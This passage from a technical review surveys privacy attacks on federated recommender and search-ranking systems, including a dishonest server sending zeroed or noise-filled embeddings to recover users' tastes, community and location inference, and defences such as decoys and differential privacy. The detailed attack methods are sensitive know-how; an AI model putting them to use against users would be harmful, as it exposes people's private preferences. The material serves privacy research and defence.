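Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these attacks on a recommender that several shops trained together. The closest experiments use networks that link products bought by the same people, but the models in those experiments don't predict purchases.

Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) used Amazon data on books, music and other products in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*. Two parties, each with 5,000 products, together trained a graph model to predict a product's average review score, a task the researchers describe as part of a recommendation system. One party then tried to infer whether books made up a third or two thirds of the other's products, using only the finished model's predictions and no training updates.

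When the model predicted only whether reviews were positive or negative, the attacker was right 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Removing the product types from the training data lowered accuracy to 72%, so leaving out a sensitive column did not fully hide it. With more detailed review scores, accuracy was between 61% and 67%. The attacker used 100 shadow models and 10,000 auxiliary products, and only had to choose between two very different possibilities, so these results show only a coarse leak.

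In *Fed-Listing*, Nakarmi, Son and colleagues (2026) attack federated graph models. Their server simulates many federations on auxiliary data, some with even category shares and others with a single category or several missing ones. It then trains a network to predict a participant's category shares from changes in the model's last layer over several rounds. One of their four datasets is an Amazon network of 13,752 computer products in ten classes. They report that the attack beats random guessing and the method of Dai and colleagues, and say it could expose a retailer's dominant and minority product lines.

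In both Amazon networks, however, each product appears once, regardless of how many people bought it. An attacker who learns that two thirds of a shop's products are books still doesn't know which products sell best, because the books might bring in less money than a small music section.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* notes that attacks on federated classifiers don't carry over directly to recommenders, because the models and training goals are different. To measure a recommender's sensitivity to food, the server would need examples of customers buying food, rather than just pictures of food. Those examples include user embeddings, which the shop keeps to itself, so the server would have to invent customers, as the attacks on single users do. The shop's training data would also include food that its customers didn't buy, as sampled negatives, which further complicates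 the method.

A recommender's update, however, has a separate row for each product, so it might reveal more than a classifier's update does, including details about individual products rather than just broad categories. But the row that moves furthest could easily belong to a product that isn't the best seller. Suppose a shop sells one product 100 times and the model already gives each sale a probability of 0.9. The errors add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10. Another product sells only 30 times, but the model gives each of those sales a probability of 0.5, so the errors add up to 15. If the customers have similar tastes, the second product's sales pull its row harder. An attack would have to correct for how well the model already predicted each product, perhaps by simulating the shop's training.

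There is some evidence that the item embeddings in federated recommenders reveal which items are popular. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (2025) describes an attack in which a participant identifies popular items from the shared model, and reports that the embeddings of these items come to resemble those of users. The attack reveals popularity across the whole federation, so it would reveal little about one shop among many, but more about a shop in a federation of two.

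## What a dishonest server or another participant can learn

Most of the attacks described so far need only a server that analyses what it receives. A dishonest server can also choose what it sends so that the result of a device's training reveals the user's tastes almost directly. The selective aggregation in the attack on shops was a mild version of this. Other participants have much less control, but they also receive models, in some systems straight from the person who trained them.

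### Sending zeros for every item

A device trains on whatever item embeddings the server sends, and the basic protocol does not ensure that they are the real ones. In *PAC Identifiability in Federated Personalization* (2020), Amazon researcher Ben London worked out what a device returns if every item embedding is zero.

The model in the proof predicts only likes and dislikes. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the user likes item $j$ and −1 if she dislikes it, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be her user embedding. One training step changes the item's embedding by

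$$\Delta \mathbf{v}_j = -\eta\,\ell'(y_j\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)\;y_j\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss, which normally depends on how wrong the prediction was. If $\mathbf{v}_j$ is zero, the dot product is zero whatever the user embedding is. The slope is then the same for every item, and the server knows its value. The user embedding doesn't move, because its own change is a multiple of the item embeddings. So every item in the batch moves by the same distance along $\mathbf{u}$, in one direction for a like and in the other for a dislike.

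Suppose the user embedding is (2, 1), the step size is 0.1 and the device uses cross-entropy loss, whose slope at zero is −0.5. The device returns (0.1, 0.05) for a liked film and (−0.1, −0.05) for a disliked one. The server divides by 0.05 and gets (2, 1) or (−2, −1). An honest-but-curious server would learn only the embedding's direction from a single row.

Only the sign is left to settle. London assumes that the user likes a share $p$ of the items in her training data, and that $p$ is below one half. The server adds up all the rows it receives, so that likes and dislikes cancel, and the remainder points against $\mathbf{u}$ if dislikes are in the majority. The attack fails only if the sampled items happen to contain at least as many likes as dislikes. After $T$ rounds with $B$ items each, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on unrepresentative samples, puts the chance of this at no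 more than

$$\exp\!\left(-2TB\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2\right)$$

Setting this equal to an acceptable chance of failure $\delta$ and solving for $T$ gives the number of rounds that is enough:

$$T \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{B\,(1-2p)^2}$$

With a 1% chance of failure and ten items per round, the bound works out as follows:

| Share of items liked | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 |
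| 0.4 | 24 |
| 0.49 | 2,303 |

A device that adds four sampled negatives for each click has a liked-item share of 0.2. The bound is also conservative. At a share of 0.1, a batch of ten contains five or more liked items less than 0.2% of the time, so a single round would nearly always be enough. If the device makes a full pass over its data instead of drawing a batch, one round is always enough, provided the server knows whether liked items make up more or less than half of the user's data.

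"PAC" in the paper's title stands for "probably approximately correct". A device is PAC-identifiable if the server can, with high probability and after a reasonable number of rounds, reproduce its like-or-dislike predictions for nearly the whole catalogue. Here the server reproduces all of them, including predictions about items the user has never interacted with. London points out that if the device's model is wrong about some share of the items, the server is wrong about the user's preferences for no more than that share. A more accurate recommender therefore leaks more accurate preferences. The bound also shows that users who like very few items are the quickest to identify, which London considers dangerous because unusual tastes can reveal a lot about a person.

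The theorem covers only likes and dislikes, but the same trick should work on star ratings. If the model is trained with squared error and predicts zero, the difference between the rating and the prediction is just the rating. In the five-film example, film A would come back as (1.0, 0.5) and film D as (0.2, 0.1). The first vector is five times as long as the second, so if ratings run from one to five stars, the user must have given film A five stars and film D one.

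The attack assumes that the device keeps its user embedding between rounds. In the 2019 Huawei system, the device recomputes the user embedding from the item embeddings each round, so if the item embeddings were all zeros, the user embedding would be too. In a system like Google's keyboard recommender, which rebuilds the user embedding each round, the embedding would stay at its starting values and reveal nothing about taste, but the rows for liked and disliked items would still move in opposite directions.

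### Would anyone notice the zeros?

London describes the attack as a theoretical construction and concedes that a device could easily detect it. A phone only has to check whether the embeddings are all zero. A user probably wouldn't notice the attack from the recommendations, because the server can send the real model again right afterwards. London also proves that adding noise to the updates slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

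A server could be less obvious and send random embeddings, as if training had just begun. RAIFLE, the gradient-matching attack by Pham and colleagues, recovered almost every MovieLens user's history from models in that state. A curious server has these conditions only at the start of training, but a dishonest one could recreate them for any device at any time. Neither paper tests this, and the scores might differ because the user embedding would already be trained. A phone would have to compare the new embeddings with those from an earlier round to detect the attack, and it wouldn't have any earlier embeddings if it were taking part for the first time.

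Google, Apple and Mozilla each supplied both the server and the software on the device, so a dishonest company in that position could leave the check out. Someone outside the company would have to inspect the software to find out.

### Altering the items

Pham and colleagues didn't need to alter anything to attack a standard recommender. Altering the items matters more for search-ranking models, where every click affects the same weights. In a simple linear model, the weight for feature $k$ changes in proportion to

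$$\sum_j e_j\,x_{jk}$$

where $e_j$ is the error on item $j$ and $x_{jk}$ is the item's value for that feature. The server sees only these sums, but it supplies the features.

Suppose two results have features (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), and the errors are 0.6 for the one the user clicked and −0.4 for the other. The two weights then change by 0.24 and 0.14. The server can solve for the errors, but because the results are so similar, a small inaccuracy in the changes would make the answer unreliable. If the server had sent the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the weights would have changed by 0.6 and −0.4, and it could see directly which result the user clicked.

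Pham and colleagues call this method *fingerprinting*. It also undermines private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets a phone fetch an item without revealing which one. If only one item in the catalogue has a nonzero value for some feature, a change in that feature's weight shows that the phone trained on that item. But fingerprinting is hard to set up when there are more items than features, and too many zeros shrink the update, which makes it harder to match.

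The other method replaces every feature with random noise. Real features overlap a lot, so different sets of clicks can produce nearly the same update. Random features give each item a distinctive pattern, which makes the item's effect on the weights easier to separate from the effects of other items.

The tests of the noise method used MSLR-WEB10K, a collection of web search results with 136 features each. Simulated users clicked on results for 12, 24 or 48 queries, with up to ten results per query, and trained a ranking model on the clicks. The table gives the AUC for users with the "informational" click pattern, one of two tested.

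| Ranking model | Results per user, at most | Real features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 120 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 240 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Linear | 480 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Neural, 16 hidden units | 120 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Neural, 16 hidden units | 240 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Neural, 16 hidden units | 480 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Random features raised the AUC from about 0.5 to at least 0.80 in every setting. The neural model has many more weights than the linear one. When each user had 480 results, the extra weights helped the attacker, but only if the features were random.

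The attack was much weaker when the server controlled only some of the features. Pham and colleagues tried this with the largest number of results per user, on MSLR-WEB10K and on MQ2007, a smaller search dataset with 46 features:

| Dataset and model | None altered | Half altered | Three quarters altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2007, linear | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| MQ2007, neural | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
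| MSLR-WEB10K, linear | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, neural | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

On the larger dataset, changing half the features gained the server almost nothing, and with the neural model even three quarters wasn't enough. This suggests that having the device compute some of the features itself would be a partial defence. However, these were the hardest settings for the server, and one with partial control might do better against users who have seen fewer results.

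Having the device compute every feature doesn't rule out the attack either. In another experiment, the server sent pictures, and the device extracted the features with a publicly known vision model. The server altered the pictures slightly so that the extracted features resembled noise it had chosen. With four times as many pictures as features and a small neural ranking model, the alterations raised the attack's AUC from 0.92 to 0.98 for one vision model and from 0.78 to 0.92 for another. They made little difference with a linear ranking model. The gains were smaller than for search results, partly because unaltered pictures already leaked so much.

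### The cost to the model and the chance of detection

Training on noise damages the shared model, but less than one might expect. In a simulation with 100 users, giving 20 to 40 of them random features lowered the quality of the final ranking by about 5% to 10%. A server that sees individual updates can avoid even this by analysing the updates from its targets and then leaving them out of the average. (Secure aggregation prevents it from leaving them out one by one, though RAIFLE has a way to isolate a target's update even then.)

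The device can look for signs of tampering in what it receives. Fingerprinting is easy to spot, since a feature that is zero or constant for almost every item is suspicious. A device could look for noise by measuring how random the features are, but this is harder because the server could blend the noise with the real values. Pham and colleagues don't measure how well blended features work, but the results for partial control suggest that a server might have to give up some accuracy to stay hidden.

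A device could also detect whether the server sent it a special version of an item's features by computing a short cryptographic fingerprint of them and comparing it with other devices' fingerprints. This doesn't help if the server sends everyone the same altered version. Different users also receive different items, so a device may have no other device to compare with, and the comparison itself could reveal which items a user received.

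Inspecting the updates is unreliable too. When Pham and colleagues plotted updates with and without tampering, they could see a difference for search results but not for pictures. The altered pictures had subtle visible flaws. The researchers think a complete set of checks is probably impractical, because there are too many ways to tamper with too many kinds of data.

Another way to avoid a dishonest server is to have participants exchange models directly, without a server. This removes the party that RAIFLE depends on, but it also gives individual models to strangers, some of whom may be fake participants controlled by one attacker.

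### Finding people with particular tastes

*Inferring Communities of Interest in Collaborative Learning-based Recommender Systems* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2023) compares what a server and an ordinary participant can learn from the models they receive. The attacker tries to find the people most interested in a chosen set of items, such as political videos or health clinics, rather than to reconstruct anyone's history.

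The attacker needs no shadow models. It picks target items from the public catalogue, runs each model it receives on them, and ranks the senders by the average score their models give those items. It guesses that the top 50 senders are the community. To smooth out differences between early and late models, it keeps a running average of each sender's models, in which each new model has a weight of 1%.

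In one demonstration on Foursquare check-ins from New York, a server looked for people who often visited health-related places. It found three users for whom such places made up at least 68% of daily visits, compared with 6.7% for users overall.

For the main tests, Belal and colleagues used each user's training history in turn as the list of target items. They defined the true community as the 50 users whose histories overlapped most with that list. In the peer-to-peer tests, each participant sent its model to one of three neighbours at a time, and these neighbours changed periodically. The table shows the share of the community that the attacker found on MovieLens 100K, with a variant of matrix factorisation. Random guessing would find 5.3% of the community.

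| Attacker | Models include the user embedding | User embedding stays on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Server of a federated system | 57.4% | 39.4% |
| One peer | 14.6% | 14% |
| 5% of peers together | 24.8% | 11.3% |
| 10% of peers together | 31% | 12.8% |
| 20% of peers together | 45% | 16% |

The right-hand column is closer to most federated recommenders, because the devices keep their user embeddings to themselves. The attacker instead invents a user who likes the target items, trains an embedding for that user, and combines it with the item embeddings from each sender. The server still found about 20 of the 50 people and a single peer found seven, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The devices in this column also limited how far their item embeddings could move, so withholding the user embedding may not explain the whole difference between the columns.

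Peers learned much more by colluding if the models included user embeddings, but very little more if they didn't. Even 5% of the participants is 47 people, and an attacker could more easily create that many fake accounts than recruit that many real people.

Belal and colleagues think a single peer did so much worse than the server because of timing, since models from different stages of training are hard to compare. A lack of models doesn't explain the gap, because those the peer received over time would have allowed it to find up to 81% of the community. Consistent with the timing explanation, the colluding 20%'s score fell from 45% to 17.6% when they stopped keeping running averages.

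Results on check-in data were similar. With the same model and user embeddings included, the server found 45% of the community on Foursquare and 57% on Gowalla, another check-in service, while single peers found between 7% and 12%. With a model designed for recommending places, single peers found only about 6%. The paper gives chance as 3.6% on Foursquare and 5% on Gowalla, but picking 50 people at random would find 4.6% of the community among the 1,083 Foursquare users and 7% among the 718 Gowalla users. If the communities in these datasets also had 50 members, single peers on Gowalla did no better than chance when the place-recommendation model was used.

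The server found small groups nearly as easily as larger ones. With communities of ten, it found 49% of the members, compared with 1% by chance. But every target list in these tests was a real person's whole history, which for MovieLens means about 100 films. A short list on one sensitive subject gives the attacker less information, and the health demonstration is only a single case.

The attack also detects what a person would like, which can differ slightly from what the person did. When Belal and colleagues tried to find the same communities with a simple membership inference attack, they found 36% of the members, compared with 57% using their own method. They explain that it is easier to infer whether someone would like an item than whether the person has used it. The attacker could therefore flag somebody who doesn't have an illness but has similar tastes to people who do.

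### Following a person's movements

A recommender for points of interest (POIs), such as restaurants and shops, trains on where people go, so a participant who inferred the items in another user's data would have a list of places that person visited. In *Physical Trajectory Inference Attack and Defense in Decentralized POI Recommendation*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2024) attacked two such systems. In both, a server only sets up the models and matches users with each other. The matched users exchange models in one system, while in the other they exchange only their models' predictions on a public set of anonymous check-in sequences.

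The attack on a user goes as follows:

1. If the attacker has only predictions, it trains a shadow model until it gives nearly the same predictions on the public sequences.
2. It divides the map into regions and measures how far the embeddings of the places in each one have moved from their starting distribution. It keeps the regions that moved most, which are probably the ones the user visits.
3. For each place in those regions, it runs several public sequences containing that place through the user's model and averages the output.
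4. A classifier decides from the average whether the user has been there. The attacker trains this classifier on a public model, for which it knows the training data.

The third step relies on a visit also affecting the embeddings of related places, such as others on the same route. People who went to the same place may have similar habits, so the attacker can use a stranger's sequence of visits in place of the user's own. If there aren't enough public sequences for a place, the attacker invents them, keeping consecutive stops less than five kilometres apart.

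Long and colleagues report high accuracy on two real datasets and against both systems. Sharing predictions instead of models therefore doesn't keep the places secret, at least from an attacker who has many public check-ins and is one of the people the system matches with the target.

### Participants in a system with a server

A participant receives the shared model only in rounds for which the server selects it. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* describes an attack for which this access is enough. The attacker compares item embeddings from those rounds to identify popular items, whose embeddings change more and for longer because more people train on them. It needs no information about anyone's history, and it uses the popular items it finds to push its own items into other people's recommendations.

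Rare items could reveal more about individuals. If only one device in a round trained on an obscure film, the change in that film's row comes entirely from that device. In plain matrix factorisation, the changes to all the rows that only this device updated would also be parallel to its user embedding. A participant in two consecutive rounds could in principle group these rows and recover part of a stranger's profile, without knowing whose it was. None of the work above tests this.

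Some designs give participants more than the average. In FedGNN, anyone who modified the app could use the neighbours' user embeddings and the shared model to estimate each neighbour's preferences across the whole catalogue, though again without learning the neighbour's name.

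## Protecting an update before it is sent

Before sending an update, a device can mix in decoy items, leave out part of the update, add random noise, or keep the item embeddings close to the values it received. These protections work even if the user doesn't trust the server. But the server builds the shared model from the altered updates, so hiding a user's tastes from an attacker usually makes the recommendations worse.

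### Decoy items

Sampled negatives are the most common decoys, although devices add them for training rather than for privacy. They hide the user's items from a server that only checks which rows changed, but not from one that analyses how the rows changed.

A model that learns from star ratings doesn't need sampled negatives, so a device has to add decoys deliberately. In FedRec, an early design that does this, the device picks some films the user hasn't rated and makes up ratings for them, using the user's average rating in the early rounds and the model's predictions later.

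The list of changed rows then no longer shows which films she rated, but the made-up ratings may reveal which films are decoys. If every decoy gets her average rating, say 3.6, a server that recovers the ratings in the update with the algebra for matrix factorisation will find whole stars for the real films and 3.6 for all the decoys. If the decoy ratings are copied from the model's predictions instead, the error on them is close to zero, so the decoys stand out because their rows barely change. Ratings drawn at random from her own mix of stars would blend in better, but they would train the model on opinions that she doesn't hold.

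A successor, FedRec++, tries to undo the damage that decoys do to the model. Some users' devices serve as helpers. They add up the decoys' contributions from other devices, and the server subtracts the total. This keeps preferences private only if the helpers don't tell the server which items were decoys.

If the device picks its decoys once and keeps them, the server cannot find the real items by comparing lists from different rounds. Drawing popular items as decoys more often than obscure ones would make the user's popular choices stand out less. With fixed decoys, however, the device would then report in every round that the user dislikes the same few popular items, some of which she would probably enjoy.

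### Sending less

*FedeRank* lets users decide what fraction of the changes to their chosen items the device sends. The device replaces the rest with zeros. It always sends the changes to unchosen items, which Anelli and colleagues assume aren't sensitive because the user may never have come across those items. They report that accuracy stayed competitive even when users shared only a small part of the sensitive changes.

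The device makes a new random selection each round, which weakens the protection over time. Suppose a user shares a tenth of the changes to her chosen items, and the device trains on a particular film in every round. After 20 rounds, there is an 88% chance that the server has received that film's row at least once.

A more serious problem is that the unchosen items reveal her tastes too. Because FedeRank trains on pairs and includes item biases, the changes for an unchosen item $j$, leaving aside the usual small penalty, are

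$$\Delta \mathbf{q}_j = -c\,\mathbf{p}_u \qquad\qquad \Delta b_j = -c$$

where $\mathbf{p}_u$ is the user embedding and $c$ is a positive number that depends on how badly the model ranked the pair. Dividing the first change by the second gives the user embedding exactly. If the row changes by (−0.6, −0.3) and the bias by −0.3, for example, the user embedding is (2, 1). The server can then score the whole catalogue for her, even if she shares none of her chosen items. (Anelli and colleagues set out to give users control over their data, and they left the analysis of attacks to others.)

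A device can also send something other than changed parameters. Pham and colleagues cite a search-ranking system in which each device sends a single number measuring how well a trial version of the model ranked its results. Gradient matching generally fails here because the number doesn't change smoothly with the user's clicks. But methods like this often produce worse rankings than gradient-based methods, and they still need noise to provide a formal privacy guarantee.

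Shortening the embeddings is less promising. Pham and colleagues' analysis implies that an attacker can be sure of a unique solution only if the update has at least as many numbers as there are items. Cutting each embedding from 64 numbers to eight still leaves eight times as many numbers as items. In plain matrix factorisation, even one number per item would usually be enough to separate the clicks from the negatives.

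### What local differential privacy promises

A device that uses randomised response might, when asked whether its user watched film A, give the true answer three times out of four and the false one otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely if she watched the film as if she didn't, so it is evidence that she did, but not proof. Anelli and colleagues note that FedeRank could use randomised response if devices also sent fake changes.

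*Local differential privacy* limits that ratio for every message a device could send and every pair of histories its user could have. In the form that Pham and colleagues use, a randomised process $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible messages,

$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The film example has an $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

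Epsilon limits how much a message can change an attacker's beliefs. If the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that the user watched the film, a message can raise that to about 40% at most when epsilon is 1, and to about 97% when epsilon is 5. When epsilon is 500, a message could multiply the attacker's odds by a number with 218 digits, so the limit guarantees practically no protection. Noise at that level may still hinder an attacker, but only experiments can show how much.

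To apply differential privacy to an update, the device scales the update down if it exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise in proportion to that maximum. Without this limit, an unusual history could change the model by more than the noise can hide, so no finite epsilon could be guaranteed.

The device also has to add noise to the rows it didn't change. London analyses a version that leaves those rows at zero to send less data, and describes it as differentially private if the device also limits the size of its update. Under the definition above, though, this version could protect only the likes and dislikes, because the server still sees exactly which items the device trained on.

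### How noise affected the attacks

Yuan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the uploaded item embeddings and repeated their shadow-model attack. Each cell below shows the attack's F1 followed by the recommender's hit rate. The column headings show the standard deviation of the noise.

| Model | Dataset | No noise | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | MovieLens | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
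| Neural | Steam | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.33 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Neural | Amazon | 0.65 / 0.22 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.29 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.12 |
| Graph | MovieLens | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.24 / 0.31 |
| Graph | Steam | 0.60 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.51 |
| Graph | Amazon | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.16 |

Only the strongest noise brought the attack close to random guessing. With the neural model, that noise reduced the hit rate by between 44% and 67%.

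Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise works only with a large loss of accuracy. This fits the neural model better than the graph model, where the strongest noise reduced accuracy by between 13% and 26%. On Steam, the middle noise level cut the attack's F1 from 0.60 to 0.34 and barely affected the recommendations. They don't give an epsilon for any noise level or set a maximum length for an update, so only the experiments support these results.

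Pham and colleagues did use epsilon when they tested RAIFLE, their gradient-matching attack, on the neural model. They set the maximum length at 0.1 and $\delta$ at $10^{-8}$. With these values, one can estimate how much noise each epsilon requires.

| Epsilon | Approximate noise per number | AUC on MovieLens | AUC on Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
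| 100 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| No noise | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With an epsilon of 1, the attack did no better than guessing. With an epsilon of 100, it did little better than guessing on MovieLens, but on Steam it still ranked a real choice above a negative item 72% of the time. The same epsilon can therefore leave users of one service much more exposed than users of another.

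RAIFLE's result on MovieLens at an epsilon of 100 is surprisingly poor. The noise was about 0.01 per number, the same as the middle level in Yuan and colleagues' tests, where their attack had an F1 about twice that of guessing. RAIFLE did far better than their attack without noise, so it should do at least as well here. The reason may be that the two experiments used different updates. RAIFLE may also perform poorly on noisy updates because it fits every number in the update, including the random part. If so, an attack designed for noisy updates could recover more than this table suggests.

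Pham and colleagues measured how these epsilons affect the quality of search ranking, but not of recommendations. Their score is 1 for a perfect top ten. In one of their two click patterns, a linear model scored 0.315 without noise, 0.298 at an epsilon of 100 and 0.228 at an epsilon of 1. A neural model had already fallen from 0.282 to 0.228 at an epsilon of 500, and fell only to 0.223 at an epsilon of 1. They note that systems using local differential privacy often use epsilons in the hundreds to keep the model useful.

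Noise also has a drawback as a defence for shops: when it weakened the Preference Profiling Attack, it also made the shared model worse. Zhou and colleagues found the same for dropout, in which a participant randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A shop could use much less noise to hide only whether any single sale took place. That wouldn't conceal its best seller, because thousands of sales show which item is most popular and removing one hardly changes the pattern.

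### Noise over repeated rounds

Random noise averages out if the server collects enough updates. London proved this for the attack in which the server sends zeros for every item embedding. On top of the rounds needed to rule out an unlucky sample of items, the number of rounds $T$ has to satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{2\sigma^2 M^2 \ln(4I/\delta)}{B\,(\eta\,\beta\,\ell'(0)\,\tau)^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise on each number, $B$ is the number of items per round, $I$ is the size of the catalogue, $M$ is the length of the longest item embedding, and $\delta$ is now the acceptable chance that the attack fails. In the denominator, $\eta$ is the step size, $\ell'(0)$ is the slope of the loss at zero, $\beta$ is a margin for unlucky samples, and $\tau$ is how close to zero a score must be before the server is allowed to get it wrong. Because $\sigma$ is squared, a device that doubles its noise makes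 the server collect four times as many updates.

In the earlier example of this attack, the device returned (0.1, 0.05) for a liked film and the opposite for a disliked one. If it trains on two liked films and eight disliked ones, the changes add up to (−0.6, −0.3). If the device adds noise of 0.5 to every number, the noise in each number of the total is typically about 1.6, which is much larger than the total itself. But if the server averages the totals over 100 rounds, the noise falls to about 0.16, and over 400 rounds it falls to about 0.08. The server can then estimate the direction of the user embedding quite accurately.

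The theorem is consistent with differential privacy, because the epsilon for one update doesn't bound what a hundred reveal together. A designer has to count the *privacy budget* across rounds. In the simplest calculation the epsilons add up, so 200 rounds at an epsilon of 1 give a total of 200. Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound. Averaging 200 updates cuts the noise by a factor of about 14, so together they reveal about as much as a single update with a fourteenth of the noise. With Pham and colleagues' settings, the total epsilon is about 15. To keep the total at 1 over 200 rounds, the device would have to add about 14 times as much noise to each update.

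Each attack in the experiments above used a single update, so Yuan and colleagues' F1 of 0.25 on MovieLens doesn't measure what an operator could learn by storing a user's updates from up to 200 rounds of training. Averaging real updates is harder than in London's attack, because the embeddings change between rounds. A device can limit the risk by taking part in fewer rounds and stopping once it has used up its privacy budget.

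### Limiting changes to the item embeddings

Yuan and colleagues also proposed a defence of their own. The device adds a term to its training loss that penalises moving the item embeddings away from the values the server sent:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \mu\,\lVert V_i - V \rVert$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the ordinary loss, $V$ is the set of item embeddings the device received, $V_i$ is the device's changed copy of them, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still reduce its errors by changing the user embedding, which stays on the device. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty tested, $\mu = 1$.

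| Model | Dataset | F1, no penalty | F1, penalty | Hit rate, no penalty | Hit rate, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | MovieLens | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Neural | Steam | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Neural | Amazon | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Graph | MovieLens | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Graph | Steam | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Graph | Amazon | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

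They conclude that the defence reduces the attack to random guessing in every case, with a negligible effect on the recommendations. The MovieLens and Steam results support the claim about the attack, but the Amazon results don't. With the neural model, the attack's F1 on Amazon never fell below 0.31 at any penalty strength. With the graph model, it fell to 0.23 under a weak penalty but rose again as the penalty got stronger. The defence was therefore least effective on the dataset with the shortest histories. The effect on the recommendations wasn't always negligible either, since the graph model lost 21% of its hit rate on Steam.

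For the neural model, the defence still harms recommendation quality much less than noise does. On MovieLens, a penalty of 0.4 made the attack no better than random guessing, while the hit rate rose slightly, from 0.369 to 0.374.

Pham and colleagues retested the defence on the neural model using the RAIFLE attack. RAIFLE had an F1 of 0.38 on MovieLens and 0.32 on Steam, compared with 0.21 on both for the shadow-model attack.

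The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two attacks select different numbers of items. The shadow-model attack selects as many as the user liked, while RAIFLE selects every item whose estimated label is above 0.5. Selecting half of the items at random would score 0.29 and selecting all of them 0.33, rather than the usual 0.2 for guessing. The MovieLens result is slightly better than either, but the Steam result might not reflect any real information. An AUC would have settled this, but Pham and colleagues don't report one for this test.

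So the retest casts some doubt on the defence but doesn't show that it fails. There are other reasons not to rely on it. A penalty limits how far a row moves, but a small movement can still show which way the training pushed it. The server normally chooses the training settings, so it can include the same penalty in its simulations. Unlike differential privacy, the penalty doesn't guarantee a limit on what a better attack could find.

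### Text-based and generated embeddings

Some designs from 2025 and 2026 share embeddings based on descriptions of the items, or have the server generate embeddings for new items. An embedding based on a film's plot might reveal less about the people who watched it than one learned from their clicks. But most privacy tests of these designs use weak attacks or measure leakage of something other than users' choices.

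The participants in *FedCRF* are companies. Each one runs its products' titles, descriptions and brands through a pretrained text model, adapts the results with a second encoder and uploads the adapted versions. The company trains this encoder on its customers' interactions, so the uploads reflect those interactions as well as the product text.

The paper's only privacy test is the similarity attack, which guesses a product's buyers from the buyers of similar products. The paper concludes that the protection is effective because the attack's F1 was only 0.009 to 0.054, but almost any attack would have a low F1 because it is so hard to find the right buyers among thousands of users. In the kitchen dataset, the average product has about 14 buyers among 18,028 users. Naming 14 users at random would give an F1 of about 0.0008, while the attack's best F1 on this dataset was 0.013. The paper also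 doesn't report the attack's F1 on an unprotected system.

A stronger test would use the changes between uploads, as the shadow-model attack and RAIFLE do. *FedCRF* has not been tested this way, but it might resist such an attack fairly well, because a single encoder produces the embeddings of all the products, which mixes the effects of different sales.

*MDiffFR* deals with new items that nobody has clicked on yet. The server generates embeddings for them from random noise, guided by their descriptions. Devices still upload ordinary embeddings for older items. In the privacy test, an attacker who knew the text features of some items tried to reconstruct those of others from the generated embeddings. The reconstructions had almost no correlation with the real features. This is good for a company with confidential product descriptions, but it doesn't show that users' clicks are private, because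 the new items have no clicks and the test left out the ordinary uploads.

The same paper adds Laplace noise to the uploads and reports only a slight loss of accuracy. On a set of food videos, the share of relevant new videos in the top 50 was 19.2% without noise, 15.4% at a noise scale of 10 and 17.2% at a scale of 50. The improvement with much stronger noise is suspicious. Averaging over the 6,549 users removes most of the noise, but at a scale of 50 it would still leave noise of about 0.9 on every number. The recommendations may not have depended much on what the devices uploaded. The paper didn't run an attack on the noisy uploads.

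*Federated User Behavior Modeling for Privacy-Preserving LLM Recommendation* describes its disguised text embeddings as encrypted, but the server still groups them by meaning, so they must retain much of that meaning.

Beková and Alves (2026) found in *Encoded but Exposed* that an item's meaning can be enough to identify it. They took embeddings of films and books from six common text models and tested whether an attacker with the same model could tell which item each embedding represented. The attacker embedded either titles from a list or its own descriptions, written by a language model, and looked for the closest match.

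The score is the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of one divided by the position of the correct item in the attacker's list. It is 1 if the right item always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With 5,000 candidates, guessing would score about 0.002. These are the results for one of the six models:

| Text behind the embedding | What the attacker had | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
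| Title and description | Titles | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Title and description | Its own descriptions | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Description only | Titles | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Description only | Its own descriptions | 0.71 | 0.60 |
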